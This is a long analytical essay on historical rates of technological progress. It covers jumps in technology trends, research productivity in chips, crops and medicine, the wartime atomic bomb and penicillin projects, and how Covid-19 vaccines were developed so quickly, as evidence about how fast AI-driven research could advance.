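| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | about 8,500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
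| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of passengers and of weapons | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
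| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

No single cause explains all ten, but several involve a threshold. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020), one of the study's main authors, points out that early aeroplanes improved steadily for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required without stopping. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, when a plane finally had the range, planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, and all those gains entered the record at once.

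A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' military data averaged 288 knots. The first missile to succeed therefore had to be about 24 times as fast as the previous record, even if rockets had been improving smoothly.

Two of the events followed surprises in basic physics. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only a few years before the bomb. They had also believed that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, until a new family of ceramic materials raised the record above 90 in 1987. In other cases, the builders pursued a quality that few others wanted. The German army seems to have built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and accepted a small shell and poor accuracy in exchange for range. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the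 *Great Eastern* to weigh about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it.

Money and persistence also mattered. Most of the eight-year wait between the two telegraph cables came from a lack of support, and the American businessman Cyrus Field kept raising funds and founding companies until the second cable worked. Grace thinks his efforts may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. This speed-up of one project is a different quantity from the 1,335 years in the table.

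People could have foreseen some of these events. Anyone who had plotted the speed of rockets against that of planes could have predicted a jump once rockets reached intercontinental range. There was much less warning of nuclear weapons. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think them possible a few years before their first use. A predictable jump can still do harm. The intercontinental missile cut the time a weapon needed to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, which left leaders much less time to respond.

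Many famous inventions are missing from the table. AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity from the printing press, Eli Whitney's cotton gin or the use of penicillin against syphilis. It also found none in the two AI trends it examined, the strength of chess programs up to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition up to 2012. An invention can still have a large effect without a discontinuity, and society can be unprepared for it if people were not watching the trend.

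### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. This share is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions of sudden change, partly by offering a bounty, and then pursued those for which it could find data. It may have missed jumps in trends it studied for only part of their history, which would lower the share, but the deliberate search for jumps probably had a larger effect.

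Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 of them had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that about a third of the big ones, or four, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. If a technology does have such a jump, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at roughly 1%.

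Sempere's sample is better but his measurements are weaker, because he relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. He also suspected that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. The guess of one-third has a little support, since AI Impacts had found a large, robust discontinuity in three of the eight technologies that both studies examined. But those eight had caught AI Impacts' attention because they looked sudden, so the true share may be lower. The two studies are compatible with a rate of around one technology in ten, though neither establishes it.

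Whether a technology shows a sudden jump depends partly on the measure. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they may not have improved explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development costs spread over the nine bombs that the United States had built by 1946. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

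AI Impacts suggests that this pattern arises because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and so find the small gains as they go along. In qualities that few people pursue, large gains can go unfound until somebody wants them. The data fit this explanation, since the 16 trends that describe a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 had 0.7. Jumps can still be dangerous, though. Nuclear weapons were dangerous because one aircraft could now destroy a city, which cost per ton of TNT doesn't measure.

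The jump in message speed was similarly narrow, because it applied only to short messages. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts tracked the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018 and found that it grew smoothly.

Even with one measure and one set of data, the result can depend on which curve is fitted to past progress. Under AI Impacts' usual assumption that progress is linear or exponential, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876. But the warships' growth was accelerating, and all eleven jumps disappear with a curve that allows for this. The *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. However, the same curve would have predicted ships of unlimited size by the late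 1860s, and nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A curve that fits past acceleration well can therefore fail soon afterwards.

### What follows a jump

Whether a century of progress could happen in a decade depends less on a single jump than on the rate of progress after it. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign of further fast progress.

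*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and five million times as powerful by 1960. That is about ten doublings in 15 years, compared with one every 605 years before the atomic bomb. The record temperature for superconductors also began to rise faster, going from 0.41 kelvins a year to 5.7.

A sudden jump can open up a new line of work, as nuclear physics did, or it can reach the limit of what someone is willing to pay for. The pyramids are an example of the second. Egyptian builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

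### The rising effort behind steady progress

AI Impacts measured results and mostly ignored how much research went into them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured both. (Benjamin Jones, whose model treats research as a bundle of tasks, is a different person.) The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

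Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out the calculation in an earlier working paper with the same title:

1. A doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year. The economists treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.
2. To measure effort, they add up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, they use patents to estimate the share that went to semiconductors.
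3. They divide the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This turns dollars into the number of researchers that the money could have hired.
4. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.
5. Since growth stayed at 35%, growth per researcher fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year.

If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as much research effort would have made the number of transistors on a chip grow 18 times as fast, doubling about every 40 days by 2014.

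The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts, and other definitions give factors from 8 to 26. If the economists missed research by small, forgotten companies in the early years, they have overstated the rise in effort. They tried to avoid this by including firms such as Fairchild, which was necessary because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of their estimate of the industry's research in 1971. Even so, no plausible correction would eliminate an eightfold fall in research productivity.

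The working paper applies the same method elsewhere:

| Field and period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (research on seeds) | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 (research on seeds) | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New medicines approved in the US, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, 1968–2011 (clinical trials) | 24-fold | 25-fold |
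| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Average crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year, while research effort multiplied. Research productivity in corn fell by a larger factor than effort rose because yield growth also slowed. The size of the fall again depends on how effort is defined. If the definition is broadened to include research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity fell 12-fold for corn but rose 1.3% a year for cotton. Cotton is an exception to the paper's summary that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere the researchers looked.

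The record for medicines is more uneven. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year shows little long-term trend, while the industry's research effort rose by 6% a year. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered. Counting approvals gives minor and major drugs equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also measured years of life saved from particular diseases, using scientific publications as a proxy for effort. For cancer as a whole, this measure of productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Its overall fall from 1975 to 2006 was 1.2-fold if all publications count as effort, but 4.8-fold if only clinical trials do.

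Across the whole economy, new technologies, including computers, helped to keep growth going but did not fully make up for older ones running out of easy improvements. If they had, research as a whole would have stayed as productive as ever, and the growth of total factor productivity would have risen along with research effort. Instead, effort rose by 4.3% a year, the estimate that Forethought uses, and the growth rate fell by a little less than half.

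### Is this the right measure?

The most basic criticism is about what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count as one idea anything that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. *Should-Read*, a brief comment from the economic research organisation Equitable Growth, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on this definition but asks why it should be the benchmark.

The choice of measure makes an enormous difference for chips. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, and took 18 times as many researchers. Measured as transistors added per researcher, productivity rose about 165,000-fold instead of falling.

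The objection is much weaker in the other cases. Crop yields only about doubled, so measuring gains in bushels instead of percentages would reduce the fall for corn from 52-fold to about 26-fold. The figures for new medicines already use plain counts, and they still fell. If the level of technology in the American economy rose three- or fourfold over the seven decades, a similar switch would still leave a fall of tenfold or more.

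Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That question is also more useful for judging how fast technology could advance, because living standards grow by percentages and Forethought measures progress the same way. The chip record therefore shows that more researchers are needed to keep up the same percentage growth, not that researchers have become less capable or achieve less.

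Fields also differ in ways the yearly figures don't show. Chip research became 18 times less productive over 21.5 doublings of density, so each doubling made a given amount of effort only about an eighth less effective. For the economy as a whole, Forethought's figures imply a loss of about four-fifths per doubling. Research productivity in chips fell quickly from year to year because the field was advancing so fast, but it fell quite slowly relative to the progress made. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so steeply because effort rose so steeply. A field that behaves like chips would gain far more from a surge of research than one that behaves like the economy as a whole, but whether AI software behaves like chips is a separate question.

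### Why both records can be true

The two studies measure different things. A discontinuity is a change in the level of one measure, often a narrow one. Research productivity compares the growth rate of a whole field or economy, usually over decades, with the research effort that produced it. For example, a superconductor that works at 90 kelvins breaks a record on the day it is discovered, but it does not by itself make factories more productive.

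Averaging also smooths out jumps. In the trends AI Impacts selected, large and robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years in each trend and accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress on average. The rest came from smaller steps or less certain jumps. An economy contains thousands of such trends, and any jumps come at different times, so the total can grow steadily even when parts of it jump. The whole economy would jump only if many important measures jumped at once.

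Rising effort also doesn't prevent jumps. The first nuclear weapons came from both new physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. In the economists' record, gradual increases in effort have usually sustained progress without accelerating it. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and the growing difficulty of finding new ones has offset the gains from extra researchers about as fast as those researchers arrived.

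A surge might work differently, because research effort could for a while grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Forethought's argument requires effort to rise about a thousandfold in a decade, and neither record shows growth close to that. American research effort grew about 1.5-fold per decade, and chip research roughly doubled. Among the fields in the working paper, clinical trials on breast cancer grew fastest, at about 2.5-fold per decade. Intel's research grew about fourfold per decade as it went from a new company to a very large one. AI Impacts did not measure effort systematically, although some of its ten events, such as the bomb, involved a sharp rise in spending on one project.

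Part of the reason is that a thousand times today's ten million researchers would be ten billion, more than the number of people alive. Societies also need time to educate researchers, pay them and equip their laboratories. Software that can do research would remove the population limit, so historical growth rates are a poor guide to how fast AI research effort could rise.

Past growth is also limited evidence of what a sudden rise in research effort would achieve. From a long record of steady growth, we can infer only the ratio of the two exponents in the idea production function, l for duplicated work and b for ideas getting harder to find, and not either one alone. The past century would look the same if l were 1 and b were 3.2, or if l were 0.5 and b were 1.6. But if research effort suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would at first become 1,000 times faster in the first case and only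 about 32 times faster in the second.

Bloom and colleagues use l = 1 for their main results and 0.75 as a check. They note that economists haven't agreed on a value, and that duplication could be worse in a sudden expansion than in a gradual one. This uncertainty is why estimates of the effort needed for a century of progress in a decade vary so widely. Better evidence would have to come from cases where someone multiplied the effort on a problem within a few years, and the clearest of these are single wartime projects.

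## Wartime research, 1939 to 1945: the atomic bomb and penicillin

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that civilian scientists start work on new weapons. Within a year the resulting committee had grown into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The same agency ran the early American work on the atomic bomb and helped bring penicillin, which cures once-deadly infections, into mass production.

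OSRD increased research effort much faster than any field in the economists' record. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) puts its spending at $6.2 million in the financial year 1941 and $167.5 million in 1945, a 27-fold rise. Bush took most of his scientists from other work. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that by October 1941 OSRD research had involved 78% of America's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD administrator, wrote that progress in pure science mostly stopped during the war. The urgent projects therefore went faster partly at the expense of other research.

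### How OSRD saved time

Before the war, the American government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. OSRD bought research from universities and companies under a new kind of contract, which stated the problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. The agency could review a proposal within a week. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract. Contracts typically ran for about six months, and OSRD extended them if the work was going well. These practices removed much of the waiting that Blekhman complains of in biomedicine today.

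When nobody knew which method would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. In May 1942 there were five candidate methods of making the explosive material for a bomb. Three would separate uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, from ordinary uranium, and two were types of reactor that would turn uranium into plutonium. Suppose, for illustration, that each method had an even chance of working in time, independently of the others. Trying three would then give an 88% chance of at least one success, and trying five would give 97%. If all five cost the same, going from three methods to five would raise the cost by two-thirds and the chance of success by only nine percentage points. Funding several methods at once is a deliberate form of the duplication that economists call stepping on toes.

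OSRD worked differently on radar. Britain had already supplied the crucial component, so engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mostly improved the technology step by step.

The agency also spent money on production before it had proof that a method worked. The leaders of the bomb research proposed building pilot plants for all five methods while the laboratories were still testing them, and the Army began construction. By the spring of 1943 the project had dropped the centrifuge method, and it soon dropped the heavy-water reactor too. Overlapping the steps this way wastes money on failures, but each step no longer has to wait for the one before, as the bottleneck rule assumes it must.

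### The bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months later. The American effort was small for about the first three of those years. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in 1939, but its work cost only a few hundred thousand dollars even after its budget tripled. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon.

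The push to build an atomic bomb came from Britain. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build. The chairman of the American committee did not pass on the British report, so a British emissary came to find out why and persuaded Bush and other senior scientists that the British were right. Roosevelt told Bush to proceed in October 1941, and by late 1942 the Army's Manhattan Project was moving from research to production.

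Making enough fissile material was a bigger problem than understanding fission. On 2 December 1942, physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so the Army needed whole industrial sites. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reports that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about half a million people worked on it before the war ended. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

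Most of that effort was not research. The workforce at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, never exceeded a couple of thousand. OSRD's contracts for fission research came to $19 million, about 1% of the project's total cost. That figure understates the share of research, because scientists kept doing essential work after the Army took over, but faster physics alone would not have been enough to build the plants.

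In late 1942 Bush forecast that the bomb would cost $400 million and that production would start around the start of 1945. His date was about half a year too early, and he underestimated the cost fivefold. Wellerstein thinks the date was close partly by coincidence, because the project did not follow the route Bush expected.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 that a mould produced penicillin, a substance that stopped bacteria from growing, but little came of the discovery for a decade. In 1939 a laboratory at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified penicillin, which made clinical tests possible. The team could not make enough for those tests and could not get British drug companies to produce it during the war, so Florey went to the United States for help in 1941.

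OSRD was one of several contributors to the development of penicillin, which had been discovered and purified before the agency became involved. Its medical committee organised meetings with reluctant drug companies, passed information between them and negotiated exemptions from antitrust law, which might otherwise have stopped competitors from working together. A government laboratory experienced in growing moulds worked on raising the yield. The companies paid for their early production themselves, and another agency, the War Production Board, later helped them build large plants.

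Gross and Sampat report that penicillin output rose from 10 million units a month in 1941 to 40 million in 1942, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Treating one patient took about a million units, so monthly output was enough for about ten patients in 1941 and 650,000 in June 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. They also report that supply met military and civilian needs by 1943, but the 425 million units they give for December of that year would have been enough for only about 425 patients. Mid-1944 is therefore a safer date for mass production.

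OSRD also backed a rival approach, making penicillin by chemical synthesis. Some scientists promised results within months, but the chemistry proved much harder, and the agency closed the programme once the mould-based method had succeeded. The synthetic work may have delayed production, because companies had less reason to build large fermentation plants if a chemical process might soon make them obsolete. The knowledge gained still helped chemists develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

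The search for a malaria drug shows how little a large increase in research can achieve if the obstacle is elsewhere. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One product, chloroquine, transformed malaria treatment but arrived too late for the war. The Army instead used atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Soldiers disliked its side effects, and cases fell sharply only after researchers showed that it was safe and effective and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it.

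OSRD's medical programme also tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions, in ways that current rules would forbid. Some of its speed may have come from exposing people to risks they could not easily refuse.

### How many years did the war effort save?

The two projects look more alike if the clock starts with the push for production:

| | Atomic bomb | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | December 1938 | 1928 |
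| Push for production begins | late 1942 | late 1941 |
| Result | first test, July 1945 | mass production, mid-1944 |
| Time from discovery | 6 years 7 months | about 16 years |
| Time from the push for production | about 2½ years | about 2½ years |

The speed-up of either project cannot be calculated from these times alone, because there is no sound estimate of how long either would have taken without the emergency.

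Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, warns that nobody can know what would have followed if one past event had not happened. He still thinks the United States probably would not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the British push, but he does not say how much later it would have come. He also quotes a letter in which the physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote that Americans would have found fission within weeks if the Germans had kept their discovery secret.

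The project might also have gone faster. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* says that six more months of work on the centrifuge would have led to a bomb by the spring of 1944. This is the premise of an alternate-history book rather than a historian's estimate. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, though, so the project may have abandoned one of its best options.

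The war delayed penicillin's development in Britain and sped it up in the United States, and Gross and Sampat do not estimate the net effect. The decade of neglect after Fleming's discovery does not show that the war saved many years, because the Oxford team had begun its work before OSRD existed, and British companies could have helped to develop the drug in peacetime.

The wartime record has no baseline, so it cannot establish how much faster research goes when effort multiplies, and the two exponents in the idea production function remain as uncertain as before. It does show that governments can remove administrative delays and overlap steps that are usually done one after another, and that large-scale production can still take years afterwards.

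### When the wartime model works

OSRD's projects produced nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents and 2,500 scientific articles. In related research, Gross and Sampat found that the agency had lasting effects on the direction of American invention and on where high-technology industries grew. It also became a model for government funding of research after the war. These effects are easier to document than the speed-up, but a count of inventions includes some that people would have made anyway. Gross and Sampat also caution that some of their evidence comes from OSRD's own leaders, who had policies to promote.

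Gross and Sampat think the model suits acute crises, in which delay does great harm and many problems need attention at once. It also helped that much of the basic science already existed, that OSRD's main customer was the American military, and that Bush had direct access to the president and an almost unlimited budget. OSRD could also send scientists to the front to find out why a device was failing and to train the people using it.

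Climate change meets few of these conditions. The users of climate technology are companies and households all over the world, many of which would have to replace equipment they already own. Gross and Sampat still consider OSRD a better guide to such a problem than the Manhattan Project, because OSRD managed dozens of programmes for different users, whereas the bomb project had one goal and one customer. They similarly criticise the American response to Covid-19 for concentrating on vaccines. They base these judgements mainly on one successful agency, without comparing it with similar agencies that failed.

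The wartime model is also a poor guide to speeding up technology as a whole. Bush could concentrate the country's best physicists on radar and fission because he was willing to leave other questions unanswered, and a physicist who joined one project was not available for another.

### What people could foresee

There was almost no reliable warning of the bomb before 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard filed a secret British patent on nuclear chain reactions in the mid-1930s, but he knew of no reaction that would work and proposed starting the search with the wrong elements. Wellerstein told Grace that people at the time were perhaps right to see Szilard as something of a crank. Even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi, one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, thought a bomb too speculative to worry about much.

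By March 1940, Frisch and Peierls understood the main dangers of an atomic bomb. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), a short paper for the British government, they explained that a uranium bomb could probably destroy the centre of a big city, that the wind would carry its radioactivity for miles, and that its use would almost certainly kill many civilians. No shelter would protect people on a large scale. They argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another, so Britain should start production even if it never intended to attack.

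They were much less accurate about the engineering. They thought a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235, when it needs many times more, though they admitted that this amount was their main uncertainty. They also thought that separating the uranium-235 might take only several months. They were right that Germany might have had the same idea, but they had no evidence that it was building a bomb. According to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, records show that the German effort did not get far. The fear of losing a race was reasonable and drove the American project, but Germany was much further behind than the scientists feared.

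Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a government advisory body called the Interim Committee concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), arguing that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that a treaty would need. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

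Their argument about the spread of the weapon had several steps:

1. Secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics.
2. The United States could not control all the uranium, since the Soviet Union almost certainly had deposits of its own.
3. A larger stockpile would not remove the danger, because a weaker country might strike first out of fear.
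4. Only an international agreement with real inspections could prevent an arms race. Inspectors could ration uranium ore or keep track of every pound of it.

The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the end of the war. The report underestimated the weapon's power, predicting that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test reached about that level five weeks later. The report also placed less trust in deterrence than Frisch and Peierls had. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which favours Frisch and Peierls's view so far, but a single nuclear attack could reverse that judgement.

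The Interim Committee reconsidered its position on 21 June and reaffirmed it, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, three weeks after the first test, and Nagasaki on 9 August. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

Attempts to control the spread of the bomb began before the Manhattan Project. In 1939 Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused and published results suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. During the war Bush urged the Secretary of War to support international control, and in September 1945 he warned President Truman that a secret arms race could lead to "a very unhappy world". Many people, including some in the military, took international control seriously until relations with the Soviet Union broke down.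 Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found that the same questions about controlling nuclear material and restraining an arms race were still unresolved sixty years later.

These decisions were harder because secrecy kept most people from discussing the bomb and the project's speed left the government only weeks between the first test and the first use. But more time might not have been enough. Franck and his colleagues believed that every major power would want to prevent nuclear war but that a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement, and a slower project would not by itself have created that trust.

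## Biology: faster vaccines and medicines, and easier weapons

The Covid-19 vaccines come closer to having a baseline than the wartime projects do, because companies had already developed many vaccines. They also show which parts of a medical project can go faster and which cannot.

### Eleven months from genome to vaccine

The company Moderna made one of the first two vaccines authorised in the United States. Its main dates in 2020 were:

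| Step | Date | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 10 January | 0 |
| Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finish the design | 13 January | 3 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 66 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | 199 |
| Moderna announces the trial's first result | 16 November | 311 |
| American regulators authorise emergency use | 18 December | 343 |

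Accounts of when the genome appeared differ by a day or two. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* counts 63 days from the finished design to the first dose. The other early vaccine, from Pfizer and the German firm BioNTech, was slightly faster overall. Ball's *The lightning-fast quest for COVID vaccines* dates its first emergency approval to 2 December.

How much faster Moderna's project was depends on the comparison. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, says a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, and an earlier GAO publication gives a range of 10 to 15 years. Moderna's project was between 11 and 16 times faster than those figures. It was about four times faster than the previous record, a mumps vaccine that Harvard Public Health says took four years and was licensed in December 1967.

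The record may be a fairer comparison than the average. Averages include vaccines against difficult targets, and *From Bench to the Clinic* reports development times of 15 years for rotavirus and 28 for chickenpox. The coronavirus was a fairly easy target, whereas four decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine. Moderna and Pfizer were also the fastest of many competitors, so comparing them with the average successful vaccine exaggerates how much the emergency sped up a typical project.

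Designing the vaccine took three of the 343 days. If an AI system had produced the same design instantly, the project would have taken 340 days, a speed-up of less than 1%. Nearly all the time saved in 2020 came from other steps.

### What ran in parallel and what could not

Vaccine trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests the response in up to a few hundred people, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine works in a much larger group. Companies normally finish and review one phase before starting the next, and build up production last. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a study of the American government's vaccine programme, describes how six companies changed this order:

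- They started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The government took on much of the financial risk and had committed about $13 billion to the whole effort by the end of 2020.
- They overlapped the trials. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1.
- They shortened the pauses between phases. One company said it would normally take six months to review its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, and this time took three weeks.
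- At least half of them began testing in people before completing some of the animal studies. They relied on results from earlier vaccines made with the same technology, or did the animal work at the same time.

European regulators also began letting companies submit data as it arrived instead of waiting until they had a complete file, according to *mRNA*, a review of the technology.

Like OSRD, the programme paid for several approaches at once. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an analysis in which about a third of vaccine candidates for infectious diseases succeeded in trials. If each of the six candidates had that chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would have been about 91%.

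Some steps took nearly as long as before. All six companies tested their vaccines on small groups before large ones. Moderna's vaccine needed two doses 28 days apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Those two waits account for three of the eleven months. A phase 3 trial must also continue until enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. That wait was shorter in late 2020 because the epidemic was spreading fast.

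Two months of follow-up was already a compromise, since a normal application includes at least six, although GAO notes that most side effects appear within six weeks. Severe allergic reactions, at 11 per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's, were discovered after the rollout had begun. The trials could not show how well a single dose worked, and the first ones left out pregnant women and most children. One company said it had no time to find the smallest effective dose and might be giving people more than they needed. If smaller doses had worked, scarce supplies could have vaccinated more people.

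Manufacturing became the next bottleneck. The programme had aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month companies had released 63.7 million, enough to give two doses to about a tenth of Americans. Suitable factories and trained staff were scarce, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, and that speed saved a great many lives. But by early February 2021, Covid-19 had killed more than 2.2 million people worldwide, nearly all of them before a vaccine could have reached them. Most of the early doses went to countries that had ordered in advance.

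### Thirty years of earlier work

Moderna could design its vaccine in three days because most of the research was already done. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow the instructions to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. To target a new virus, a company changes the instructions and keeps nearly everything else. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* adds that research on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS had already shown that the spike was a good target.

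*Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a history by the American think tank IFP, traces the idea of mRNA as a drug to 1988. Experiments published in 1990 showed that injected mRNA could produce proteins. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that the body would not reject it. Leading journals turned the paper down, and funding agencies refused to support the work. The University of Pennsylvania eventually licensed the patents to a small equipment company for $300,000. BioNTech started in 2008, and Moderna turned to vaccines in 2013. The Covid-19 vaccine took 32 years to develop if counted from 1988 instead of January 2020.

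IFP concludes that the main obstacle was a lack of money, since most of the remaining practical problems were solved within months once governments paid. That is plausible for manufacturing and refrigeration, but less certain for the earlier science, because more money in 2000 could not have guaranteed the 2005 discovery. IFP says doubts about mRNA were reasonable at the time, because similar vaccines had failed against HIV. Even in early 2020, many experts thought a different technology, developed at Oxford, was more promising.

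The neglect helped in one way, by building up a stock of undeveloped vaccine ideas. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* points out that low profits leave many of these ideas stuck in universities after an early demonstration, ready to be developed when funding becomes available. A surge of funding can use up the stock quickly, and later surges would have less to draw on unless AI or human researchers refilled it.

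Existing vaccine technology can be adapted quickly. In 2023, according to *New Vaccine Platforms*, updated Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about three months after American regulators chose which strain to target, because mRNA manufacturing is efficient. But Stanley Plotkin, who invented the rubella vaccine, told Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination, that vaccines against new diseases would probably take "at least four or five" years in future. That would be a lasting speed-up of two- to fourfold, much less than was achieved during the Covid-19 emergency.

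### What AI has sped up since

The best-known use of AI in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Laboratory methods had determined about 200,000 structures in half a century, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million. AI has therefore made predicting a structure thousands of times faster, though experiments are still needed where a prediction is uncertain or a protein changes shape.

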